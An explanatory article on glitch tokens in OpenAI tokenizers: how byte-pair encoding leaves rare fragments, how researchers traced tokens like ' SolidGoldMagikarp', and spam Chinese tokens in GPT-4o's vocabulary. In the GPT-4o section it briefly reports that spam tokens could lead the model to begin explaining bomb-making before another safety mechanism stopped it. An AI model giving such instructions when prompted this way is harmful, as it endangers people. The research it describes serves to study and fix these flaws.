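# Lao Mein on glitch tokens and the Chinese tokens in OpenAI's tokenizers

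## Tokenizers, glitch tokens and the findings of 2023

Lao Mein is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, a discussion forum where artificial intelligence is a major topic. In 2024 he studied the vocabularies of OpenAI's language models. Before a language model reads text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, strings of characters or bytes that the model reads as single units. The tokenizer can only use tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. A few tokens on such lists, known as glitch tokens, make models misbehave. On his forum profile, Lao Mein describes his work as solo research on glitch tokens and tokenizers, and lists bioinformatics as his other speciality.

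Lao Mein published two posts on the subject, on 20 and 21 September 2024. For the first, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), he went through the GPT-2 glitch tokens that Watkins and Rumbelow had listed in *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) and tried to find out where each had come from. His main finding about Chinese is in a few comments on his page for short notes, *Lao Mein's Shortform*, not in either post. He had looked for Chinese spam among OpenAI's tokens, found none, and then realized that he had been searching the vocabulary of GPT-4, where every Chinese token was either ordinary conversation or related to code. He estimated that roughly a third of the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, were spam. He was comparing the contents of the two vocabularies, and he reported no case of GPT-4 failing on a Chinese token.

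OpenAI has published the three vocabularies discussed here. The documentation of two third-party programming libraries, docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0* and docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.0*, lists which models use each one. The newest has 200,000 tokens, according to the cloud-computing company Modal.

| Vocabulary | Number of tokens | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| r50k_base (also "gpt2") | 50,257 | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
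| cl100k_base | about 100,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |
| o200k_base | about 200,000 | GPT-4o and later models, at least up to GPT-5.6 |

OpenAI had a few others, among them p50k_base for some models between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they matter little here.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

All three lists come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, because translation models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled words outside them poorly. A model that works with pieces of words can build an unfamiliar word from familiar parts.

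The sample program by Sennrich and colleagues runs on a toy text of four distinct words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. It starts from characters and adds a symbol for the end of a word. OpenAI's tokenizers start from the 256 possible values of a byte. Computers store all text as bytes, so no script or symbol can fall outside the vocabulary. The procedure below uses bytes, numbered from 0 to 255, and omits the end symbol.

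Count every pair of neighbours inside the words. The letter "e" stands directly before "s" nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". "s" before "t" also comes to nine, and "w" before "e" to eight. Take the commonest pair (in a tie, the one that came up first), join it into a new token, "es", and give the new token the next free number, 256. That number is its token ID. Then count again from scratch. The recount matters: "w" before "e" has now dropped from eight to two, because the "e" in "newest" has gone into "es". Seven rounds produce this:

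| Round | Pair | Count | New token | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 256 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 257 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 258 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 259 |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | 260 |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | 261 |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest | 262 |

The text began as 79 single letters and now takes 29 tokens. Somebody has to choose the number of merges, which is the method's only setting. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The lowercase word "lowest", which is not in the toy text, becomes "low" and "est", or tokens 259 and 257.

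Token IDs therefore roughly follow the order in which the tokens were created, with short, common strings earlier and longer, rarer ones later. In *SmartyHeaderCode*, the LessWrong writer AdamYedidia (2023) gives the example of the GPT-2 tokenizer, which turns "Hello world!" into 15496, 995 and 0.

The toy vocabulary also contains unused tokens. After round seven, the text consists of "low", "newest", "est" and some single letters. The tokens "es", "lo", "ne" and "new" were steps towards longer tokens and no longer occur in the text, but they keep their places in the vocabulary and their IDs. Sennrich and colleagues described this in a 2015 footnote. Their vocabulary contained "safeguar", every instance of which had been merged into "safeguard". They never found such a token in their test data, and suggested undoing the merge if one appeared. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026)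 study these leftover tokens and argue that they waste space in the vocabulary and make models more vulnerable to unusual input.

A leftover token matters because of how a model uses IDs. The model receives IDs instead of letters. For each ID it stores a row of numbers, the token's embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears in text. It also computes a score for each ID as the possible next token. The number of embeddings and scores must be fixed before training begins, so developers build the vocabulary first and don't change it afterward. A model trained on the toy text would never receive ID 261, "new", during training. If a user then typed "news", the tokenizer would produce "new" and "s", and the model would have to use an embedding that no example had shaped.

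A token can also be missing from the training data because developers can build a BPE vocabulary from different text, often a smaller sample. Suppose they build the toy vocabulary and then, while cleaning the training data, remove every page containing "newest". ID 262, this time a whole word, stays in the vocabulary, but the model is never trained on it. Both kinds of token are usually called under-trained tokens. Whether OpenAI's data for GPT-2 differed in this way can only be inferred, since the company mentioned no second body of text in its paper on the model.

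### The discovery of February 2023

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were not looking for faulty tokens. At SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, they were developing a method to find prompts that push a model toward a chosen output, and this led them to study how embeddings lie in relation to one another. They sorted the embeddings of the r50k_base tokens into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a set of centres, and looked up the token nearest to each centre. One would hope for a word typical of its cluster. Run after run they got the same handful of strings, which had nothing to do with the clusters: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the front is part of the token.)

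Their initial guess, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, was wrong. Many lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in GPT-J, an open model with the GPT-2 vocabulary. But in the largest version of GPT-2, the strange tokens tended to lie as far from the average as possible, so a token's position was a useful clue but couldn't define the group.

Web searches for the strings turned up little. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked ChatGPT to repeat them and found that it could not. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".

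They turned this into a test by writing twelve versions of one request, such as "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?" They mostly used GPT-3's davinci-instruct-beta, because ChatGPT was changing from day to day and did not let users set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time. Repeating a string is about the easiest thing to ask of a language model, so a failure is informative.

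GPT-3 also turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". Its responses to other tokens included claims not to have heard, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and insults. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." Some answers changed between runs even at temperature 0. One reader of the post spelled the name with a capital K, "SolidGoldMagiKarp", in a question about Paul Revere's ride and got a fluent reply with the string intact, probably because this spelling has no token of its own and the model received several ordinary tokens instead.

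Rumbelow and Watkins next ran the whole vocabulary through the test. Simple pattern matching on GPT-3's answers ruled out all but a few thousand of the 50,257 tokens. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problematic tokens. They classed 241 of these as merely confusing. For instance, "bsite" came back as "website", an unsurprising error for a fragment that almost never appears alone. About 133 were truly strange, and later additions brought that list to 141, or roughly 0.3% of the vocabulary. The division between the two groups was a judgment, and Rumbelow and Watkins wrote of degrees of anomalousness.

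The term "glitch token" caught on within days. In the stricter sense, it means a token that is in a model's vocabulary but that the model cannot repeat or interpret normally. LessWrong's reference entry, *Glitch Tokens* by Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), defines the term more loosely as any token that produces anomalous output.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a partial explanation for the glitch tokens. Many of the strings looked like debris from web shops, game logs and Reddit threads (several were the usernames of people who counted upward together on Reddit). Such material could have been in the text used to build the vocabulary but mostly absent from the more carefully chosen training text. The model would then have seen hardly any examples of these tokens, leaving them under-trained. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that they had no good argument for why such tokens should be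 near the average embedding, and commenters soon proposed other explanations for the failures themselves.

By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the older GPT-3 models still malfunctioned when people used them through OpenAI's developer tools.

### The search of cl100k_base

A new vocabulary fixed the problem more thoroughly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came with cl100k_base, which has no single token for " SolidGoldMagikarp". It splits the name into the common tokens " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", and GPT-4 repeats the name correctly. Almost every glitch token on the 2023 list was also split up. Nobody had to retrain the model on the missing strings, because the IDs that had caused the trouble no longer existed.

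In April 2023, AdamYedidia searched for glitch tokens in the newer token list, cl100k_base. He could not repeat the clustering because OpenAI had published the list but not the embeddings of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He relied on the order of the IDs and took a slice from the end, 98,000 to 99,999, where he expected the longest and rarest strings. He looked only at tokens made of Roman letters and spaces, because a model may fail on a string full of brackets and quotation marks simply by misjudging where the string ends. The restriction was sensible, but it also excluded any Chinese tokens in the slice.

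He used two kinds of prompt. One was the repeat test, and the other asked the model to spell the token with hyphens between the letters. Spelling is a good deal harder, because a model can repeat a token by copying its ID from the prompt, but to spell it, the model must have learned from other text which letters the ID stands for. He automated part of the work with a script, but warned that it produced a fair number of false positives, where the model had failed for some ordinary reason, so flagged tokens still needed checking by hand.

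Among 2,000 token IDs, AdamYedidia found three tokens that he called unspeakable: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as if they were not in the prompt, while GPT-3.5 tended to make something up. Through OpenAI's API, at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated "SmartyHeaderCode" as "AndHashCode" and "HelloAPolynomial" as "Hello". One reader could reproduce only the failure on " davidjl", and AdamYedidia replied with his exact prompts and outputs.

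Milder cases were far more common. When he asked the models to repeat names from program code, such as "edTextBox" and "legalArgumentException", they did so correctly, but they sometimes made mistakes when spelling them. Word endings like "ournemouth" occasionally caused errors in GPT-3.5 but almost never in GPT-4.

Two of the three worst tokens appear to come from code. A commenter traced "SmartyHeaderCode" to Smarty, a template system for PHP, and "APolynomial" also looks like a name from code. The third, " davidjl", is the only one that was already a glitch token in r50k_base. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, connects it with the Reddit user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in the counting forum. He reports that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The ID he gives, 23282, must be from the older vocabulary, because AdamYedidia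 found the token at an ID above 98,000 in the new one.

Other readers extended the search down to ID 86,000 by asking ChatGPT to repeat about twenty tokens at a time and looking for blanks. Their worst cases, " JSBracketAccess", "CppGuid" and " PropelException", also look like program code. They also found three consecutive tokens, "useRal" (89471), "useRalative" (89472) and "useRalativeImagePath" (89473). A programmer had misspelled "relative", and the mistake had spread widely enough to become a token. The merges that built it are side by side, as "new" and "newest" are in the toy example.

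The search covered about 14% of cl100k_base, all of it at the end of the vocabulary. One commenter objected that this would probably miss many glitch tokens, since " petertodd", one of the strangest in GPT-3, had the ID 37444, only three quarters of the way through that model's vocabulary. The objection seems right. The 2023 results show that cl100k_base had glitch tokens, most of them scraps of code, but not how many it had in total.

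These lists don't apply to OpenAI's newer models, because o200k_base has its own tokens and numbering, but the repeat test is still useful. In January 2025, Willison (2025) reported in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that someone had run the test on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The test found several anomalous tokens, including " Nameeee", which the models interpreted sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a piece of mathematics.

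## How Lao Mein traced glitch tokens to their sources

The repeat test shows which tokens a model fails on, but not how those strings got into the vocabulary. Watkins and Rumbelow had tried to answer that question in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, mostly through web searches, but they couldn't trace a few of the strings. They had no idea where "?????-?????-" came from, and they expected that " practition" would "probably remain a mystery". Lao Mein took the remark about " practition" as a personal challenge.

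Lao Mein studied GPT-2. OpenAI never released that model's training data, so he searched OpenWebText, a public re-creation of it, and read the text around each glitch token's string. He also prompted GPT-2 with the string, because a model tends to continue a string with whatever usually followed it in training. Finally, he looked at the token IDs, which were surprisingly informative.

In the first of his two posts, Lao Mein reported that he had found a cause or source for almost every token on the 2023 list. A day later he posted the full catalogue, *Glitch Token Catalog - (Almost) a Full Clear*, on LessWrong. Two tokens, "?????-" (ID 25658) and "?????-?????-" (ID 31666), kept the list from being complete. The shorter one appears in three places in OpenWebText and the longer one doesn't appear at all, so there was hardly any context to read. Prompting didn't help either. Most glitch tokens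 cause trouble only when a prompt asks about them, but these two disrupt GPT-2's output even when they are the whole prompt, and it sometimes continues with long rows of hyphens and semicolons.

### Leftovers of merging

In *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* (2024), a note on his shortform page, Lao Mein set word fragments beside the longer tokens that contain them and counted the OpenWebText files with each. These are some of his figures:

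| Fragment | ID | Files | Longer token | ID | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 | " practitioner" | 32110 | 9,942 |
| "ortunately" | 4690 | 14 | "fortunately" | 6668 | 4,329 |
| " volunte" | 7105 | 34 | " volunteer" | 13904 | 20,037 |
| " behavi" | 6598 | 65 | " behaviour" | 9172 | 20,497 |

OpenWebText has 20,610 files, each with many web pages. The counts must be of tokens rather than letters, since every file with "practitioner" also contains the letters "practition". The tokenizer produces the token " practition" only when the word is malformed. Most of the 13 examples are misspellings, such as "practitioneer" and "practitionner", or words broken at the end of a line. A few writers used "practition" as a verb.

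GPT-2 glitched on " practition" and "ortunately" but mostly handled " volunte" and " behavi" correctly. Lao Mein estimated from this that glitches begin when a token appears in fewer than about 15 files. Four tokens are too few for an estimate that precise, because a limit of 20 or 30 files would separate them just as well.

He was puzzled that a vocabulary would contain such rare strings. A commenter suggested that they were intermediate steps that byte-pair encoding leaves behind when it builds longer tokens. Lao Mein adopted the explanation and named the fragments BPE subtoken artifacts. The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain " practition", " practitioner" and " practitioners", so " practition" is not specific to GPT-2's data.

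The commenter soon had doubts, because " behavio" is not a token, although it seems to be a necessary step between " behavi" and " behavior". That step is unnecessary because a merge can join two tokens of any length, just as "new" and "est" became "newest" in the toy vocabulary without passing through "newe". The IDs also rule out " behavi" as a step towards " behavior", since " behavior" is number 4069 and " behavi" is number 6598, so the full word was created first. The explanation still holds, but the fragment was more likely a step towards the British " behaviour".

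One of the 13 files contains " practitionerr", and Lao Mein couldn't see why the tokenizer split it into " practition" and "err". He had thought that BPE always takes the longest token it can, which would give " practitioner" and "r". *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that BPE applies merges in the order the tokenizer learned them, regardless of length. The tokenizer learned "err" (ID 8056) well before " practitioner" (ID 32110), so it joins the last three letters first, which leaves no separate "er" to attach to " practition". An extra letter at the end of a familiar word can therefore produce a token, such as " practition", that wouldn't appear if the word were spelled correctly.

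### What the token IDs give away

Lao Mein also found a way to spot suspicious fragments using only the tokenizer, by looking for a fragment whose ID comes just before that of a longer token containing it. For example, " TheNitrome" has the ID 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" has 42090. BPE creates tokens by repeatedly merging the most common pair, and numbers them in that order. Suppose that a new fragment occurs 500 times, and that the same token follows it in 499 of them. That pair has a count of 499, so BPE merges it soon afterwards, and the longer token gets an ID just after the fragment's. If the fragment had often occurred elsewhere, the pair's count would be lower and many other merges would come first. A small gap between the IDs therefore suggests that the fragment hardly ever occurs outside the longer token, and that its own token will rarely appear in a model's training data.

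The web-shop token "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" shows the same thing in more detail. The IDs of two of its fragments, "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline", are so close to its own that the fragments can hardly have occurred anywhere else. The ID of "oreAnd" is a little further away because that fragment also occurs in OpenWebText in names from program code, such as "IgnoreAndReturn" and "RestoreAndExit".

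The gap is much larger between "GoldMagikarp" (42202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453). Lao Mein attributes it to the layout of Reddit pages, which often show a username twice, once as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" and once by itself. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space, so it can't be used right after the slash, but "GoldMagikarp" can be used in both places. That is enough to give the shorter token a higher count and an earlier place. He also suggested that the tokenizer processed more of this user's posts later in training, but BPE doesn't work that way, since every round counts the whole text.

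A wide gap does not rule out a glitch token, though. " practition", his best example, comes 6,439 places before " practitioners" and 14,481 before " practitioner". Its occurrences were divided between the two words, so neither pair was nearly as common as the fragment itself, but together they accounted for almost all of its occurrences. Searching for small gaps will find fragments with one dominant continuation but miss those with several.

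Lao Mein noted that small gaps can also be misleading. "EStream" and "EStreamFrame" fit the pattern, but in OpenWebText "EStream" almost always appears as the start of "EStreamControl". Both names belong to a Python library. In 2023, a reader had guessed that "EStreamFrame" came from a shop selling bicycle frames.

He also used neighbouring IDs, more loosely, to guess where a string came from. "natureconservancy" is number 41380 and "assetsadobe" is 41382. Watkins and Rumbelow had attributed the first to the Nature Conservancy of Canada and could not find the second anywhere online. GPT-2 continued "assetsadobe" in the same way almost every time, and Lao Mein concluded that both strings came from copies of pages on nature.org, the site of the American Nature Conservancy. "GoldMagikarp" is close to "412" (42215) and "411" (42224), which fits an origin in the Reddit counting forum. Neighbouring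 IDs only show that two strings were about equally common, as many unrelated strings are, but the guess about nature.org is persuasive because GPT-2's continuations also support it.

### A corrupted apostrophe and a Minecraft program

Several glitch tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are repetitions of "ÃÂ". Watkins and Rumbelow had concluded that the text used to train the tokenizer must have contained a lot of it. Lao Mein counted 9,468 instances of the 64-character token (ID 35496) in OpenWebText, all from archive.org, the Internet Archive's website.

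On his shortform page, Lao Mein asked how anyone could produce tens of thousands of these characters in a row, and a commenter traced them to repeated encoding errors. Most computers store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for a plain English letter and several for other characters. A curly apostrophe takes three bytes. A program that reads UTF-8 as an older encoding with one byte per character turns the apostrophe into three characters. Saving those as UTF-8 takes six bytes, which the next misreading turns into six characters, and the count doubles with each further round. About half of the characters are invisible control codes, and after three rounds the visible ones are "ÃÂ¢ÃÂÃÂ", which contains "ÃÂ" three times.

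From then on, each round doubles the copies on both sides of the cent sign. Eighteen rounds produce 32,768 copies, the cent sign and another 65,536 copies, for a total of 196,609 visible characters. The commenter had found exactly this string on archive.org in place of an apostrophe. One such apostrophe fills 3,072 of the 64-character tokens, about a third of all those Lao Mein counted. BPE would also have built these tokens by doubling, since joining two identical neighbours makes a token twice as long.

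Nearly all occurrences of the token "@#&" (ID 48193) in OpenWebText come from one file, which contains it 3,299 times in a single text full of program code that Lao Mein could not identify. The other 24 files that contain the token have it once each, as censored swearing, which is how Watkins and Rumbelow had interpreted it.

One commenter saw signs of the game Minecraft and wondered whether the symbols were garbled compiled code. Another recognized programs for ComputerCraft, a Minecraft modification that adds computers players can program in Lua. The sequence "!@#&" stood wherever a line of code should have ended, apparently because somebody needed a substitute for line breaks and chose one that seemed unlikely to occur in the code. This one text contains more than 99% of the instances of the sequence, though in nearly all of the files where it appears, it is used as swearing. Lao Mein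 thought that the text was used to build the tokenizer but was missing from the training data.

This token is also some evidence against the limit of 15 files, because it appears in 25 and was on the 2023 list. However, that list is based on answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT, while the limit is based on answers from GPT-2.

### Numbers up to 999

While looking into the counting forum, Lao Mein noticed that GPT-2 had single tokens for many multi-digit numbers. He then checked the newer vocabularies and was dismayed to find the same in GPT-4o's, where "693" is token 48779. In the comments on his post, he added that o200k_base has a token for every number below 1,000 and none above 999. The IDs don't follow numerical order ("740" is 37779, "741" is 47572 and "748" is 39478), so he reasoned that nobody had added the numbers by hand, but he thought OpenAI must have removed the longer ones manually.

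He was right about the first point and wrong about the second. Before merging, the tokenizer splits text into pieces using a fixed pattern, and merges never cross between pieces. The pattern for o200k_base, which appears in code hosted on Docs.rs, limits each number piece to one to three digits (`\p{N}{1,3}`), so "1234" becomes "123" and "4" before BPE begins. If OpenAI used the same pattern when it built the vocabulary, no four-digit tokens could have formed, so there were none to remove. BPE still created the number tokens within that three-digit limit in order of frequency, which is why their IDs are scattered.

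Singh and Strouse describe the same rule in cl100k_base. GPT-3's vocabulary did not follow it, and whether a three-digit number got its own token depended largely on how often the number appeared. GPT-2's vocabulary has a five-digit token, "76561" (ID 48527), which Watkins and Rumbelow list in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023).

Lao Mein blamed these tokens for the GPT models' poor arithmetic, and a reader asked whether adding commas to the numbers would help. Singh and Strouse had already tried this on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers. The tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Commas make it group them from the right, as people do, into 8, 302 and 080. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well.

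Most of GPT-3.5's errors came from sums whose answer had more digits than either number. The digit groups in the answer then no longer lined up with those in the question, and the model got only about 8% of such sums right. Three-digit tokens did little harm to addition when the groups lined up.

### How common the leftovers are

Lao Mein guessed that low-frequency tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary like GPT-4o's. In February 2026, Sun and colleagues published a systematic count of leftover fragments in six tokenizers. For each token they calculated the ratio

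R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the token itself occurs in a large collection of English web text, and F₂ is how often the tokens built from it occur. A low ratio means that longer tokens have taken over nearly all of its occurrences.

The ratio alone would also flag useful pieces such as "re", which scores low only because so many words contain it. The researchers therefore measured how varied each token's neighbours were, using entropy, which is high when many different neighbours are about equally likely. Almost anything can follow "re", while "includ" is nearly always followed by "e", "ing", "es" or "ed". They counted a token as a leftover only if its ratio was low and the neighbours on at least one side were predictable.

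| Tokenizer | Tokens examined | Leftovers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 107,963 | 4,394 | 4.07% |
| Qwen | 94,376 | 4,784 | 5.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 4,686 | 6.48% |
| GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 128,856 | 10,337 | 8.02% |
| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 7,966 | 8.12% |
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15,584 | 10.36% |

The often-quoted share of about 10% is for Gemma 3, a Google model, and is the highest of the six tokenizers. The researchers used different cut-offs for the last three, which follow OpenAI's variant of BPE, so small differences between these and the first three mean little.

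The 8% figure for o200k_base is far above Lao Mein's guess, but a leftover is not necessarily rare in absolute terms or a glitch token. In a rough check using his file counts, " practition" scores about 0.0005 against the two longer tokens he listed for it, and " volunte" scores about the same against its four. They are equally redundant by this measure, yet GPT-2 had trouble with one and mostly handled the other. They differed in how many examples were left for the model to learn from. Lao Mein expected newer models to have fewer problems of this kind, since their much larger training data would contain enough misspellings and broken lines for them to learn even the odd fragments.

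He had also been surprised that OpenAI kept the fragments, because he thought they would be easy to find and remove. They are easy enough to find, but removing them takes some care, because a tokenizer without " practition" may be unable to produce " practitioner". Sun and colleagues left the merges in place. Their program, LiteToken, lets the tokenizer run as usual, splits any leftover fragment in the result into its parts, and then merges the parts again without using that fragment. For instance, the original Qwen tokenizer splits " corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions", and LiteToken changes this to " corruption" and "s".

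They tested LiteToken on Qwen and Llama models without retraining them. On ordinary questions, scores fell by less than half a percentage point. LiteToken helped with misspelled input. The researchers altered 10,000 questions so that each contained a leftover fragment, such as by changing "assembly" to "asssembly", which the tokenizer splits into "ass" and "sembly". On the altered questions, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters lost 1.78 points with its normal tokenizer and 0.82 with LiteToken. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the losses were 0.98 and 0.29. Even without LiteToken, these losses are small, and much less serious than GPT-3 insulting a user who asked it to repeat a word.

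The count covers only tokens made of basic Latin letters, digits and symbols, so it leaves out Chinese. Sun and colleagues also came across the same kind of leftover in Chinese. Qwen's vocabulary contains the idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing") as token 115135 and its first three characters, 莫名其, which mean nothing by themselves, as token 115134.

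## Chinese tokens in three OpenAI vocabularies

A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so byte-pair encoding needs two merges to make a single character into a token, and more to make a word. The number and kind of Chinese tokens in a vocabulary depend on the Chinese text used to build it. Both differ greatly across OpenAI's three vocabularies.

### Japanese game terms in r50k_base

Several of the GPT-2 glitch tokens, including 龍喚士, 龍契士 and 裏覚醒, are Japanese words written in Chinese characters. Watkins and Rumbelow traced them to Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. 龍喚士 means "dragon caller" and appears often on the game's Japanese website. The American site uses "Dragon Caller" alongside "Dragonbound", so 龍契士 is probably the Japanese for "Dragonbound", and ChatGPT's attempted translation also suggested this. 覚醒 means "awakening", a kind of upgrade for a character. The glitch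 tokens " Leilan" and "Mechdragon" also come from the game, as does サーティワン ("thirty-one"), which comes from a dungeon sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

In February 2023 a LessWrong commenter tested how GPT-3 handled the glitch tokens. The commenter typed each one five times in a row without quotation marks, because "ForgeModLoader" and some others caused trouble only inside them. GPT-3 continued most of them sensibly, with more repetitions, a definition or some code. The commenter classed only four as truly anomalous: 龍喚士, 龍契士, "Mechdragon" and "ertodd".

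ChatGPT treated these four tokens in two ways. It replaced "ertodd" and "Mechdragon" with something that suited the context. Asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it answered "2+5=7", and it changed a Mechdragon from New Orleans into a person from New Orleans. It omitted the two tokens in Chinese characters. The commenter wrote a sentence in which a princess went on 龍契士 with her friend Beelzebub and learned the true meaning of 龍喚士. In ChatGPT's copy she "went on with her friend Beelzebub" and learned "the true meaning of", followed by a full stop. In another test the model also dropped a comma next to 龍契士, which hid the gap. The commenter tried only a few prompts, and OpenAI patched the model soon afterwards, so nobody knows how regular the behaviour was.

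### Code and everyday words in cl100k_base

None of the game's terms is on a public list of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean tokens in cl100k_base. The list has 867 entries, about 0.86% of the vocabulary. Every entry contains at least one Chinese character, so despite its label the list leaves out tokens written entirely in Korean or in Japanese syllabic script. Some entries also include part of another character. Token 25010, for example, is the end of one character followed by 除, and was probably an intermediate step in forming 删除 ("delete"), token 29706.

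Lao Mein had searched this vocabulary by mistake. He called it "very clean by comparison" with GPT-4o's and said it contained only conversational Chinese and coding terms, which he assumed came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The list supports him. It has everyday words such as 我们 ("we"), 今年 ("this year") and 北京 ("Beijing"), and many from software, including 数据库 ("database"), 验证码 ("verification code"), 不能为空 ("cannot be empty") and 微软雅黑 (the font Microsoft YaHei). The longest is 生命周期函数 ("life cycle function"), with six characters. The few entries that fit neither description are Japanese, such as 送料 ("postage") and 無しさん, part of the default name for anonymous posters on Japanese forums. Nothing on the list is recognizably about pornography or gambling.

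However, few of the Chinese tokens in cl100k_base are long enough to be spam phrases. Only about two dozen have three or more characters, compared with more than 1,600 in o200k_base. A phrase of eight or ten characters needs a long series of merges, and very few Chinese strings in cl100k_base were merged that many times. The lack of spam among its tokens is therefore only weak evidence that the tokenizer's training text was clean.

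A token for an ordinary word can still be under-trained, so the absence of spam does not rule out Chinese glitch tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens of every kind, starting with models whose embeddings are public. In many of these models, training shrinks all the embeddings slightly at each step, and only tokens that occur in the text are adjusted in ways that counteract this. An embedding close to zero therefore suggests that the model has hardly seen the token. Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the 2% of its tokens that looked most suspicious, and counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it at least a 1% chance of coming next. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the embeddings closely tracked how often each token had occurred.

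GPT-4's embeddings are not public, so Land and Bartolo took suspect tokens from other developers' models built on cl100k_base. They listed the strings as passwords in a piece of Python code and asked OpenAI's models to put each password on its own line, unchanged. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o got many of them wrong. The examples they name, such as " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL", are scraps of code like "SmartyHeaderCode", and none is Chinese. But for GPT-4o, they mention several tokens from Chinese advertisements, including " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app".

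### Counting the spam in o200k_base

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Its new vocabulary had longer tokens for languages other than English, which makes text in those languages cheaper for users who pay by the token. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, published a list of the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest came from pornography and gambling. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch".

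According to the magazine, the phrases probably come from spammers, who insert them into unrelated web pages to get them into search results. Google had indexed a page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site, and the porn site's name appears in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Hindi and Bengali did not have this problem. Deedy Das, an investor who speaks both languages, found that their longest tokens reflected ordinary news.

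When Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked GPT-4o to translate some of the long Chinese tokens, it translated words that were not in his prompt. He also told MIT Technology Review that the tokens could get the model to start explaining how to make a bomb, although another safety mechanism blocked the answer just before it was complete. He did not publish those tests.

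A second article in the magazine, quoted at length in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), reported that more than 90 of the 100 longest tokens were spam. Two of the exceptions were "People's Republic of China" and "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Lao Mein also picked out the second, 中国特色社会主义 (ID 193825), in September. He vaguely remembered people making fun of a Chinese model for having Communist Party slogans in its vocabulary, and pointed out that OpenAI's had one too. The magazine took the slogan as a sign that much of the text came from Chinese state media.

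Lao Mein estimated that about a third of the Chinese tokens were spam. He linked to Cai's list and a fuller one, but gave no count to support the estimate.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted what they called "polluted" Chinese tokens in o200k_base. Their team of twelve native speakers labelled the tokens with the help of Google, because many of the phrases look innocent. For example, 青青草 means "green grass" but is also the name of a well-known piece of pornographic software. The team sorted the polluted tokens into five categories: adult content, gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and "anomalous" phrases such as 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master").

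In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that more than 23% of the tokens with over two characters relate to pornography or gambling. In their tables, however, 23% matches the share of all five categories among tokens with *at least* two characters. Among tokens with more than two, that share is twice as high.

| Chinese tokens counted | What counts as spam | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
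| The 100 longest (MIT Technology Review) | Phrases from spam websites | over 90 | over 90% |
| Three or more characters (Zhang and colleagues) | All five categories | 773 of about 1,660 | 46.6% |
| Three or more characters (Zhang and colleagues) | Pornography and gambling | 678 of about 1,660 | 40.9% |
| Two or more characters (Zhang and colleagues) | All five categories | 912 of 3,920 | 23.3% |
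| Two or more characters (Zhang and colleagues) | Pornography and gambling | 799 of 3,920 | 20.4% |
| All Chinese tokens (Lao Mein) | Not defined | no count | about a third |

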